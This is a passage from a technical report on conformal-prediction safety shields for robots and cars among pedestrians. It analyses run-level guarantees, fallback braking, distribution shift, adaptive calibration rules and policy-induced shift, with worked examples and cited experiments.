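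These rates measure the share of time steps that were safe, not the share of runs without a collision. At a rate of 0.974, a run of 40 steps contains about one unsafe step on average. In the GC tests with calibrated regions, the robot's closest distance to any pedestrian averaged between 0.24 and 0.28, below the required 0.5 (assuming both distances are in grid cells). Given the reported standard deviations of about 0.16, the robot must have come too close at least once in well over half of those runs. This is compatible with the theorem of Sheng and colleagues, which guarantees only that the long-run average over time steps is at least 95%.

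### From coverage to a safe run

A guarantee for the whole run needs regions that all hold together. Let $c_\tau$ be the car's planned position at step $\tau$ and $y_\tau$ the pedestrian's true position. Suppose the plan stays at least $d + r_\tau$ away from every forecast position, and she stays within $r_\tau$ of every forecast position. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|c_\tau - y_\tau\| \;\ge\; \|c_\tau - \hat y_\tau\| - \|y_\tau - \hat y_\tau\| \;\ge\; (d + r_\tau) - r_\tau \;=\; d .$$

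So the car keeps its distance whenever the pedestrian stays inside the regions. If she stays inside all of them with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, the run is safe with at least that probability. Lindemann and colleagues prove this for any safety measure that changes at a limited rate as the pedestrian moves. The result applies to any plan that avoids the regions, however the planner found it. The true failure rate can be lower than $\alpha$, because the pedestrian may leave her region by walking away from the road. The argument requires that she would walk the same way whichever plan the car chose, and that the car follows its plan exactly.

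Few cars could drive like this, because they would have to plan the whole drive at the start and ignore everything they saw afterwards. In the second experiment of Lindemann and colleagues, no such plan avoided all the regions for the 30-second drive. Such plans existed in their first experiment, but replanning at every step lowered the average value of the cost function by 11%.

With replanning, only the one-step regions matter, provided the shield finds a plan in every cycle. Let $1-\alpha$ be the probability that all the one-step regions hold during the run, and let $q$ be the probability that the shield at some point finds no plan. Then

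$$P(\text{unsafe run}) \;\le\; \alpha + q .$$

The replanning theorem of Lindemann and colleagues covers the case $q = 0$, which they assume without proof. They consider the assumption reasonable if the pedestrian moves little from step to step, and they note that the region for a given moment usually shrinks as that moment approaches.

### How a safe plan can vanish

The problem can still occur when the region shrinks, because the region's centre can move. Suppose the car is again 12 m from the pedestrian's level, but this time the predictor assumes that she continues at her present velocity, and calibration has set the radius at 0.9 m for every step up to 2 s. She is standing still, 2.5 m from the strip of road the car will use. All the regions end 1.6 m short of the strip, so the shield lets the car keep its speed.

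Half a second later, she is 2 m from the strip and walking towards it at 1 m/s. She has moved only 0.5 m, so she is still inside the region for this moment and no forecast has failed. But the new forecast puts her 0.5 m from the strip in 1.5 s, and the region around that point extends 0.4 m into the strip and about 0.75 m along it in each direction. The car is 8 m from her, measured along the strip.

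| Action from now on | Car's position 1.5 s later | Speed then |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | rear exactly at her level | 8 m/s |
| Brake | front 0.5 m short of her level | 2 m/s |

Both positions and every position between them overlap the region, so mixing the two actions doesn't help either. The shield can't certify any action, even though it allowed the last one and the pedestrian stayed within the regions.

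A worst-case shield cannot get into this situation. Any place she can reach in 1.5 s from her new position is one she could already reach in 2 s from the old one, so each new worst-case disc lies inside the previous disc for the same moment. A plan that avoided the old discs therefore also avoids the new ones. Statistical regions don't have this property because each depends on a fresh forecast. So the winning-region argument from the start of the report, that an agent never runs out of allowed actions, holds only within one cycle's forecast.

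### Keeping the earlier regions

One remedy is to keep using the old regions. Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, require that at each future moment the plan avoid the pedestrian's region from at least one forecast, old or new. The unsafe area for a given moment can then only shrink from cycle to cycle. If a plan exists at the start, the rest of it is therefore still allowed in every later cycle, a property control engineers call recursive feasibility.

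Because the plan may rely on any past forecast, the trajectory has to stay inside the regions from all forecasts, which is a stronger coverage requirement. Stamouli and colleagues meet it by taking each calibration trajectory's largest weighted error over all forecast times and target times. With 610 calibration trajectories of three simulated pedestrians and a target of 90%, 973 of 1,000 test trajectories stayed inside all their regions, compared with 984 for the regions of Lindemann and colleagues. This suggests that the new regions were somewhat tighter.

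In one of their simulated runs, a planner that used only the latest regions classified the robot's destination as safe at the start but unsafe two steps later, and could then find no plan. The planner that kept the old regions found a plan at every step. *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (2023) likewise calibrates regions to cover all past forecasts of the same moment, for robots with more complex tasks than reaching a destination.

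In the car example, this rule lets the car keep its speed. For 1.5 s ahead, the old region covers 1.6 to 3.4 m outside the strip, while the new region extends from 1.4 m outside it to 0.4 m inside. The two regions don't overlap, so the rule treats the whole strip as safe. If the pedestrian continues at 1 m/s, the car has passed half a second before she reaches the strip, but if she speeds up to 1.5 m/s, she walks into its side.

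The guarantee formally still holds when the two regions don't overlap. She cannot be in both at once, so at least one forecast must miss, and the encounter falls in the small share where the method permits failure. But that is a poor reason to ignore what she is doing now. Regions that don't overlap are easy to detect, so a designer could have the shield return to the worst-case set when they occur. The rule also needs a task with a fixed end, because a planning horizon that slides forward adds a new last step each cycle, and no earlier plan exists for that step.

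### Hard constraints and how far to look ahead

A planner that treats the regions as hard constraints returns no action when it can't satisfy them. Lindemann and colleagues softened the constraints in their driving simulation to avoid this, but they don't report how often a plan violated a constraint. Their safety theorem doesn't cover plans that do.

Planning further ahead makes a car less likely to enter a state from which it has no safe plan. Wang and colleagues simulated a car at a crosswalk with a speed limit of 15 m/s. They estimated a range that contains the pedestrian's next action with 90% confidence, computed everywhere she could reach with actions in that range, and kept the car out of those places. When the car planned one step ahead, it succeeded in 34.9% of runs, only slightly above the 31.8% for a car that drove at constant speed without any safety check. The success rate rose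 to 84.8% with ten steps and 98.6% with twenty.

Computation time also rose, from 0.4 s per decision with one step to 6.9 s with twenty. At its average speed, the car would travel about 100 m in 6.9 s, more than the 84 m of road in the simulation. The planner that gave the best result is therefore too slow for the situation it controls. The formal guarantee is also weak. A 90% bound at each step gives a 20-step plan a guaranteed probability of only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. Wang and colleagues note that replanning keeps the guarantee at 90%, but this applies only to the next step. Their algorithm picks the safe plan that scores best on its objective and has no rule for cycles with no safe plan.

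### A filter trained on regions

A learned filter always returns an action, because a neural network always produces an output. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) adds such a filter to an agent already trained to navigate by reinforcement learning. The filter receives the forecasts, the radii and the agent's intended path over the next seven steps. Training rewards it for staying close to that path and penalizes it for entering a region. At run time, the robot takes the filter's first action and repeats the process a tenth of a second later.

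The penalties make the network less likely to enter a region but don't prevent it from doing so, and nothing checks the network's output at run time. Strawn and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes a filter that satisfies the constraints, which training achieves only approximately. In this report's terms, their filter is closer to a second, more cautious policy than to a shield.

In 1,000 simulated runs among four other agents, the shield still reduced one learned controller's collisions from 49 to 10, while the average time to the goal rose from 7.5 s to 8.3 s. When the shield was added to a more cautious rule-based controller, timed-out runs fell from 27 to 15 and collisions from 3 to 2. A version that assumed normally distributed errors kept a greater distance from others but took 10.1 s to reach the goal.

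The 10 collisions match the permitted failure rate of 1%, but they don't confirm the guarantee for a full run, because the regions in the experiment were computed from too few calibration trajectories to support it. Strawn and colleagues divide the 1% among 80 time steps, which requires at least 7,999 trajectories under the sample-size rule for conformal prediction, and they collected 1,000. Dividing the 1% among the seven forecast steps would require only 699, but the guarantee would then cover a single forecast instead of a whole run.

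### Proposing a plan and then checking it

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for a plan from the safety check, in a scheme called "relax-then-verify". In each cycle, a planner treats the regions only as penalties, so it always proposes a path. The system then tests this path against the regions at each of the next 12 steps. If the path fails, the system runs the same test on a small library of manoeuvres, such as holding course, slowing down, or braking while going straight or turning. Among the manoeuvres that pass, it favours those with a large safety margin and smooth motion. If none passes, the robot brakes as hard as its acceleration limits allow.

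The last step differs from most earlier designs in that Guo and colleagues don't presume that braking is safe. The braking path has to pass the test too, and if it fails, the system records a moment without a certified action. Over a long run, their bound on the share of time steps with too little clearance is the sum of

- the permitted miss rate of the one-step regions, plus a start-up term that fades with time,
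- the share of steps at which the robot's sensors lost track of a pedestrian, and
- the share of steps without a certified action.

The bound is the time-step version of $\alpha + q$, with an extra term for perception. It replaces the assumption that a plan always exists with the fraction of steps that have no certified action, which the robot can count. If 20% of steps had no certified action and the permitted miss rate were 5%, the bound would be at least 25%. Guo and colleagues do not report this fraction for any of their experiments, so readers cannot calculate the bound for those experiments.

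They simulated a robot crossing a 10 m square with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians who walked towards it, across its path or in all directions, and ran each of the nine combinations ten times. With CoCoNav, the robot reached its goal in 83 of 90 runs and collided in 2. With 12 pedestrians crossing its path, it succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, while a sampling-based planner and a planner that only reacted to people's present positions each succeeded once. A planner that used conformal regions as constraints had few collisions but took large detours. With 8 oncoming pedestrians, it needed 102 s on average, compared with 39 s for CoCoNav, and never arrived within the time limit.

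A further test with 8 pedestrians walking in all directions isolated the effect of the check:

| Planner | Travel time | Closest distance to a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Regions enforced by very high penalties | 46.8 s | 0.65 m |
| Regions as mild penalties, no check | 26.8 s | 0.52 m |
| Regions as mild penalties, then the check | 28.8 s | 0.56 m |

The saving in time over the first planner is large. The check adds only 4 cm of distance, which is less than the variation between runs, and ten runs per planner would be too few to establish it. Even the collision rate is uncertain at this scale, since two sets of runs with the same crowd and method gave 10% and 20%.

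Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot with a laser scanner and a camera. The robot's own computers tracked pedestrians 10 times a second and planned 50 times a second, so the check is fast enough for practical use, unlike the 20-step planner at the crosswalk. They don't report the number of runs, collisions or successes, and they acknowledge that the calibration ignores errors in locating people.

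### When braking is a safe fallback

Braking is a safe fallback if the vehicle can stop before anyone reaches its stopping path and is safe once it has stopped. In the car example, the second condition holds by definition, because contact with a stationary car doesn't count as a failure. It doesn't hold for an aeroplane, which can't stop in the air, or for a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway. In CoCoNav, the required distance also applies to a stationary robot, so a robot that stops in the path of a walking crowd fails the test.

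A common way to meet the first condition is to take an action only if the vehicle can still stop safely afterwards. This preserves the option of stopping safely when the regions are worst-case, but the vehicle can lose that option when they are statistical. At 12 m, the shield had certified a stop in advance because the car could keep its speed for half a second and then brake without touching any region, but the new forecast half a second later invalidated that stop.

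Braking may still be the best choice there. If the pedestrian hurries at 1.5 m/s, a braking car stops just as it reaches her path, whereas a car that keeps its speed is passing in front of her when she arrives. The shield can't certify the stop, but it can still choose it, as long as it also records that it had no certified action.

Always braking can also cause a collision. Suppose the front of the car is 2 m from the pedestrian's level and she is 1.6 m from the strip. Her top speed is 2 m/s, so she needs at least 0.8 s to reach it. If the car keeps its speed, it clears her level in 0.75 s, and she cannot touch it wherever she runs. If it brakes, it needs 1 s, and she can run into its side while it is still moving at almost 5 m/s. A fallback that always brakes would therefore miss the only safe action here, which is to keep the speed. A fallback that picks the action with the highest worst-case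 value would choose it.

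## Keeping coverage when behaviour drifts

A radius set in advance keeps its coverage guarantee only while the people the car meets behave like the people in the recordings. Their behaviour may differ when the car moves to another city, when crowds get denser or when rain makes people hurry. Such a change is an external shift if the car did not cause it by driving differently. The designer can bound how much the shift reduces coverage, then reweight the recordings, enlarge the radius in advance, or adjust it as forecast errors come in.

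### How much coverage a shift can cost

Let $P$ be the distribution of the nonconformity score at the old kerb and $Q$ its distribution at the new one. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event $E$:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_{E} \, |P(E) - Q(E)|.$$

"The score is at most the radius" is one such event, so moving from $P$ to $Q$ lowers its probability by at most this distance. Coverage at the new kerb is therefore at least $1-\alpha-d_{TV}(P,Q)$. With 95% coverage at the old kerb and a distance of 0.10, coverage at the new one is at least 85%. Actual coverage can be close to this bound. If one person in ten in the new city is running for a bus and always leaves the region, while the others behave as before, the distance is at most 0.10 and coverage is $0.9 \times 95\% = 85.5\%$.

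High coverage levels are especially sensitive to drift. The same distance can raise the miss rate of a 99.9% region from 0.1% to 10.1%. Collecting thousands of walks to reach 99.9% helps little unless the designer can also argue that behaviour will hardly change.

The total variation bound can also be far too pessimistic. If everyone in the new city stands still, the total variation distance may be close to 1 although nobody leaves the region. If the old errors were rounded to whole centimetres and the new ones are not, the distance is 1, but coverage barely changes. Coverage depends only on whether the score is below a threshold, so it can be bounded using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. This distance is never larger than the total variation distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives bounds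 from it and gives an example where they can guarantee 90% coverage and the total variation bounds cannot.

Measuring either distance requires walks from the new city, and a designer who has enough of them should probably recalibrate instead. With 100 new walks, the designer can estimate the new distribution function only to within 0.136 (at 95% confidence), but that is more than enough data to set a new 95% radius. The bound is more useful before any new data exist, when the designer has to assume the distance.

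### Reweighting the recordings

Some shifts change how often situations occur but not what people do in them. A car that used to drive mostly by day may start working evenings, for example. Let $w(x)$ be the likelihood ratio, which says how many times more common situation $x$ is now than in the recordings. Each walk, including the new one, gets a share of the total weight:

$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N+1} w(X_j)}$$

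The radius is the smallest $r$ for which the calibration walks with scores up to $r$ have a combined share of at least $1-\alpha$. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rank rule.

Suppose the 99 walks at the kerb, 90 by day and 9 at night, came from traffic that was 90% daytime, and half of the car's encounters are now at night. Each day walk then weighs $0.5/0.9 = 5/9$ and each night walk weighs $0.5/0.1 = 5$. When the car meets someone at night, the day walks weigh 50 in total, the recorded night walks 45 and the new walk 5. The recorded walks have exactly 95% of the weight, so the radius is the largest of the 99 errors instead of the fifth largest. With one fewer night walk, no finite radius would reach 95%.

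This correction requires the true ratio and assumes that people behave in each situation as they did before. Counting night encounters is easy, but a ratio for crowd density, speed and weather together has to come from a model, which may be wrong. Weighting also can't correct for a situation that nobody recorded, such as snow. Using separate radii for day and night would also keep coverage when the mix of day and night changes, but the night radius would require at least 19 night walks.

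When the designer doesn't know the ratio but expects behaviour to drift slowly, recent walks can simply count for more. Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, bound the coverage lost with weights $w_i$ fixed in advance. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the guarantee is

$$P(\text{covered}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde w_i \, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

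Here $Z$ is the sequence of calibration walks followed by the new walk, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with walk $i$ and the new walk swapped. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the bound by comparing the scores before and after the swap. For independent walks, each distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between walk $i$ and the new walk.

Suppose there are 2,000 walks, and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 from one walk to the next. With equal weights, the average walk is 1,000 walks old, so the coverage loss can reach $2 \times 0.0001 \times 1{,}000 = 0.20$, and a nominal 95% region is guaranteed only 75% coverage. If the weights fall by 1% with each walk of age, the weighted average age is 99 and the guarantee is 93%. But the 2,000 walks are then worth only about 200 equally weighted ones. The new walk also holds 1% of the weight, so the region is infinite for any coverage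 target above 99%.

### Enlarging the region in advance

Robust conformal prediction asks for coverage under every distribution within a stated distance $\rho$ of the calibration data. For total variation, the designer adds the possible loss to the target and uses the score of rank

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha+\rho) \rceil.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.04$, the region has to cover 99% at the old kerb, which takes at least 99 walks instead of 19. Once the distance $\rho$ reaches 0.05, no number of walks is enough, because one person in twenty could then do anything and only the worst-case disc is guaranteed to contain them.

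Other distances describe milder changes. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for shifts in which every score may grow by up to $\varepsilon$ and a share $\rho$ of the scores may change arbitrarily. With 999 walks, $\alpha = 0.05$, $\rho = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ m, the radius is the 971st smallest error plus 0.2 m, compared with the 950th smallest error when there is no shift.

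A margin wide enough for every city would make the car very cautious everywhere. Rahaman and colleagues keep the margin smaller by generating calibration data for the current conditions. They assume that one measurable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, summarizes those conditions. Before deployment, they train a diffusion model (which turns random noise into samples resembling its training data) to produce synthetic forecast errors for any value of this quantity. At run time, the car measures the quantity, draws synthetic errors for it and sets the radius from them. The margin then has to cover only the difference between synthetic and real errors.

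They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with one controlled car and two other agents. In the original calibration data, the other agents stayed in their lanes. In ten test environments, they moved slightly faster and drifted sideways by increasing amounts. The measured quantity was the other agents' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The researchers trained the generator on five of the environments and aimed for 90% coverage of the whole path.

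When the car planned only once, at the start, it often violated safety under the method of Lindemann and colleagues, which used fixed calibration data. Using synthetic errors without a margin also led to violations. With a margin, the regions kept their 90% coverage in all ten environments and safety was nearly perfect, whether the margin came from test data or from a theoretical bound on the generator's error. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where coverage had dropped, so a lack of collisions would not have shown that the regions were valid.

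The guarantee requires a margin at least as large as the true distance, and estimating that distance takes real data from the new conditions. For conditions with no data, Rahaman and colleagues use data from the most similar conditions they have. This seems reasonable when behaviour changes smoothly, and four of the five unseen environments lay between two that the generator had trained on. It would be much harder to defend for a condition unlike any in the data, such as the first snowfall. Generating more synthetic errors doesn't help, because they contain no new information about real pedestrians.

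Speed may be another obstacle. Planning alone took about 42 ms per step, and the total with 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors stayed below 0.5 s. But each simulation step lasts 0.125 s, so a computation that took nearly 0.5 s would finish too late.

### Adjusting the miss rate after every step

Adaptive conformal inference needs no assumption about how the new conditions relate to the old. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ in the rank rule by a rate $\alpha_t$ that changes after every checked forecast:

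$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the learning rate. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which tends to enlarge the next region. With $\alpha = 0.05$, 19 covered steps cancel the effect of one miss on $\alpha_t$.

The guarantee follows from adding up $T$ updates:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha T = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}$$

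The right-hand side stays bounded because $\alpha_t$ cannot run away. At or below 0, the region is infinite, so the next step can't be a miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. At or above 1, the region is empty and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and so

$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha \right| \;\le\; \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{\gamma\, T}.$$

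This guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary. *When World Models Lie* (2026) states two conditions that are easy to overlook: the region must become infinite when $\alpha_t \le 0$, and the program must not clip $\alpha_t$ to between 0 and 1. A shield can use the worst-case disc in place of the infinite region, but it loses the guarantee if it caps the region at the largest recorded error.

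### What the rule does in the gridworld shield

Sheng and colleagues use this rule in a shield for a robot on a grid, with a 5% target, a learning rate of 0.0008 and a window of the last 30 errors. In their worked example, the latest forecast was off by 0.068, which is within the radius of 0.736, so $\alpha_t$ rises from 0.0495 to 0.04954. The rank is $\lceil 31 \times 0.95046 \rceil = 30$, so the radius is the largest of the 30 errors.

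The selected error stays the largest in the window for a long time. From this starting point, the rank moves down only after 375 consecutive covered steps. It moves up after 23 consecutive misses, when $\alpha_t$ falls below 1/31. The shield would then have to fall back on the worst-case disc, because a window of 30 errors has no rank 31.

Nearly all the adaptation therefore comes from the window. A large error enters the window immediately and keeps the radius large for the next 30 steps. For one-step forecasts, a run of 23 misses would require each error to be larger than all 30 before it. Such a run is unlikely in steady traffic, but the formula for $\alpha_t$ does little to prevent it.

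The guarantee is also very slow. Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.05$, the bound is $0.9508/(0.0008\,T)$, which drops to 0.01 only after about 119,000 steps, or almost 3,000 runs of 40 steps. That figure covers deviations in both directions. A shield needs protection only against too many misses, and for these the same argument gives

$$\frac{\alpha_1+\gamma}{\gamma\, T} = \frac{63.5}{T},$$

which reaches 0.01 after 6,350 steps. Even this rules out nothing in a single run of 40 steps.

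A higher learning rate tightens the bound but makes the region erratic. At $\gamma = 0.05$, the two-sided bound reaches 0.01 after 2,000 steps. But one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.05 to 0.0025, and a shield with a window of 30 must use the worst-case disc for the next 12 steps. Guo and colleagues saw this kind of overreaction in their tests of CoCoNav, where adaptive conformal inference repeatedly produced infinite regions after a shift.

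*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods. They limit how far $\alpha_t$ can be from the value that would give the right coverage, and the designer doesn't need to know in advance how fast behaviour will change. The bounds still apply to averages over an interval, so they don't guarantee coverage for the next forecast.

### Reacting to accumulated misses

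The radius can also be adjusted directly. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, borrow the three terms of a standard industrial controller. One reacts to the latest miss, one to the accumulated excess of misses, and an optional third to a forecast of the coming errors. CoCoNav uses the first two. Apart from a short delay, its update is

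$$q_{t+1} = P_{t+1} + K_I \tan\!\left(\frac{G_t \,\ln(t+1)}{C_{\text{sat}}\,(t+1)}\right), \qquad P_{t+1} = P_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha),$$

where $q$ is the radius and $G_t$ is the number of misses so far minus the permitted number $\alpha t$. With $\eta = 0.1$ m and $\alpha = 0.05$, the first term adds 9.5 cm after a miss and removes 5 mm after a covered step. The second is small at first but grows without limit as the argument of the tangent approaches $\pi/2$, and from there on the radius is infinite.

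The infinite radius again supplies the guarantee. Guo and colleagues prove that the share of misses in one-step forecasts is at most $\alpha + r_T$, where for all but the first few steps

$$r_T = \frac{\pi\, C_{\text{sat}}}{2 \ln T} + \frac{3}{T}.$$

The first part shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the number of excess misses allowed grows almost as fast as $T$. The table shows how far the miss rate may exceed its target, in percentage points. Guo and colleagues give no value for $C_{\text{sat}}$, so the table assumes two.

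| Steps | Adaptive conformal inference, $\gamma = 0.0008$ | Proportional-integral, $C_{\text{sat}} = 1$ | Proportional-integral, $C_{\text{sat}} = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 23.0 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 17.1 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 13.6 | 1.4 |

With $C_{\text{sat}} = 0.1$, the bound on the excess falls to one percentage point after about 6.6 million steps. With $C_{\text{sat}} = 1$, it would take about $10^{68}$ steps. A smaller constant tightens the bound, but fewer excess misses then make the radius infinite. At 0.1, an excess of 1.7 misses is enough after 40 steps. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) describes this trade-off and argues for combining several differently tuned controllers during operation.

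In practice, the controller did much better than its bound suggests. Guo and colleagues compared three ways of setting the radius, with eight simulated pedestrians walking in all directions:

| Calibration | Runs that reached the goal | Travel time | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | 20% | 58.6 s | 10% |
| Proportional term only | 100% | 29.5 s | 20% |
| Proportional and integral terms | 100% | 28.8 s | 20% |

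The big improvement comes from adjusting the radius directly, and the integral term hardly changed the outcome. It brought the radius closer to the actual errors 12 steps ahead (an average gap of 0.46 instead of 0.54), but not 6 steps ahead (0.23 instead of 0.21). The collision rates are too similar to rank the methods with so few runs.

CoCoNav also has to adapt when a crowd gets denser, even if its predictor is no less accurate. Its score is the square root of the summed squared errors of all tracked pedestrians. If every forecast is off by 0.2 m, the score is 0.4 m with four pedestrians and 0.69 m with twelve.

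### Adjusting the filter's threshold

Some designers leave the region out and adapt the test that decides whether an action is allowed. Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, do this with a control barrier function, a function of the state that is nonnegative in safe states. The filter allows an action only if the function will not fall too fast, and the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set. How fast it falls depends partly on the other agents' movements, which the robot has to predict. Write $\hat c(u)$ for the margin by which action $u$ passes the test if the predictions are right. The adapted test and its update are

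$$\hat c(u) + \lambda_k \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,(\varepsilon - \ell_k).$$

The loss $\ell_k$ compares the test the filter used with the one it should have used, given how the other agents moved. It takes the largest gap over all agents during the last period and compresses it to a number between −1/2 and 1/2. A positive loss means the test was too lenient. If the loss exceeds the target $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ falls and the test becomes stricter. Huriot and Sibai prove that the average loss over $K$ periods exceeds $\varepsilon$ by at most a term that shrinks as $1/K$. They assume bounded prediction errors and a filter that can always find an action that passes the test.

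As they point out, this bounds an average gap, not the number of collisions. The loss can also be negative, so many periods that are slightly too strict can offset one that is far too lenient.

They tested the filter on a virtual robot among recorded pedestrians on the Stanford campus. In one scene, the robot was in collision for 13 video frames without adaptation and for none with $\varepsilon = -0.2$, though it took 19.2 s to reach its goal instead of 13.9 s. Even with perfect predictions and no adaptation, it was in collision for 12 frames, because it did not follow the filter's commanded speeds exactly. A stricter test therefore made up for more than prediction errors. In another scene, with $\varepsilon = -0.1$, they varied the sampling time and the learning rate:

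| Sampling time | Learning rate | Average loss | Frames in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −0.093 | 11 |
| 4 | 100 | −0.099 | 23 |
| 24 | 1 | −0.092 | 0 |
| 24 | 100 | −0.083 | 11 |

The average losses are nearly the same and close to the target, but the collisions range from 0 to 23 frames, so an on-target average can be almost useless for judging safety.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adapts the threshold of a filter that relies on a neural network's estimate of the safety value. At every step, the network estimates how safe the task policy's next action is. One step later, the filter computes the estimate again from the new observation and records how much the first one overestimated the action's safety. The adaptive update chooses a quantile of these errors as an extra margin. If the estimate doesn't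 clear the margin, a learned safe policy takes over.

In the long run, the safety value falls below the predicted lower limit in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of steps. But the same network produces both the prediction and the value used to check it. If the network consistently overrates the safety of a situation, both before and after the action, the filter records no error. The safe policy is also learned and is not certified to be safe.

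The first test was on a simulated car that steered using overhead images, with a target of 20% and a learning rate of 0.05. Over a run of 600 steps, these settings bring the bound within about 3 percentage points of the target, so it is far more useful here than in the gridworld shield. When random disturbances changed the car's speed and steering, the learned value was below its threshold in 2.4 steps per run, compared with 3.4 for a fixed threshold and 17.8 without a filter. The guarantee would have allowed more than 100 such steps per run.

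The second task was harder. A car had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as it could among fixed and movable obstacles:

| Filter | Steps with an unsafe learned value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 50% target | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, 20% target | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 19.9 | 0.80 |

Adapting the threshold greatly reduced unsafe steps with little further loss of performance, but the car lost about four fifths or more of its goals with either filter. "Unsafe" again means unsafe according to the network. Neither task included other agents acting on their own, so the results show how the filter handles errors about the car and its surroundings, not changing human behaviour.

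### When the misses come together

A long-run average counts every step equally, but a shield's region matters most in the few steps when someone starts to move. Suppose the car observes a pedestrian at the kerb for 100 steps of 0.1 s and predicts that she will stay where she is. She stands still for 95 steps and then speeds up for the last five. While she stands, the window fills with errors close to zero and the radius shrinks to almost nothing. Once she moves, each one-step error is larger than the last, so the region misses her at all five steps, yet coverage over the 100 steps is exactly 95%.

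Longer forecasts make this worse, because the car can't check a 2 s forecast until 2 s have passed. It issues 20 more forecasts with the old radius before it registers the first miss. The car in the kerb example also needs 2 s to stop, so the update can come too late for the encounter in which behaviour first changes, although it may protect the people the car meets afterwards.

Misses tend to cluster after an external shift because rain or a new city affects many steps in a row. The adaptive rule only loosely limits how long these clusters last. The gridworld shield's guarantee allows 23 misses in a row, which is more than half of a 40-step run.

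A designer can stop quiet periods from shrinking the region by setting a minimum radius from offline calibration. This does not weaken the upper bound on misses, since enlarging the region cannot add misses. Another option is to update once per encounter and count an encounter as a miss if the pedestrian leaves the region at any step. The 5% target then applies to encounters instead of steps. With a learning rate of 0.05 and $\alpha_1 = 0.05$, the upper bound comes within one percentage point of the target after 200 encounters. However, $\alpha_t$ stays fixed during each encounter, so the rule cannot respond when the pedestrian in front of the car suddenly changes her behaviour.

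## When other agents react to the shielded agent

A relaxed shield changes how the car drives, which changes how people around it behave. Unlike a shift caused by rain or a new city, this policy-induced shift appears only once the new policy is on the road, so the designer can't record it in advance.

### How a small radius undermines itself

Suppose the designer in the kerb example starts with the worst-case radius of 4 m for a forecast 2 s ahead. The car brakes early for everyone near the road, and most people stay where they are until it has stopped. Predicting that they will stand still is therefore nearly right, and the recordings give a 95% radius of 0.9 m. With this radius, the shield lets the car keep its speed at a distance of 12 m. When people see that the car isn't slowing down, some step back and others hurry across, so fewer than 95% stay within 0.9 m of the forecast.

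Let $Q(r)$ be the radius that would contain 95% of pedestrians if the car plans with radius $r$. For illustration, assume that $Q(r) = 1.7 - 0.2\,r$, in metres. If the designer always adopts the radius just measured, the first four rounds look like this:

| Round | Radius the car uses | Radius that 95% coverage requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 m | 0.90 m |
| 2 | 0.90 m | 1.52 m |
| 3 | 1.52 m | 1.40 m |
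| 4 | 1.40 m | 1.42 m |

In the second round, the radius is 0.62 m too small, which the designer learns from encounters in which the region fails. The rounds then settle near 1.42 m, where $Q(r) = r$ and the radius is right for the behaviour it causes.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same circularity for predictions in general. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a forecast of the fastest route that becomes wrong when many drivers follow it and cause a jam. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performatively stable if it is calibrated against the outcomes that result from acting on it, rather than past outcomes. They also give conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a stable point whose loss is close to the minimum.

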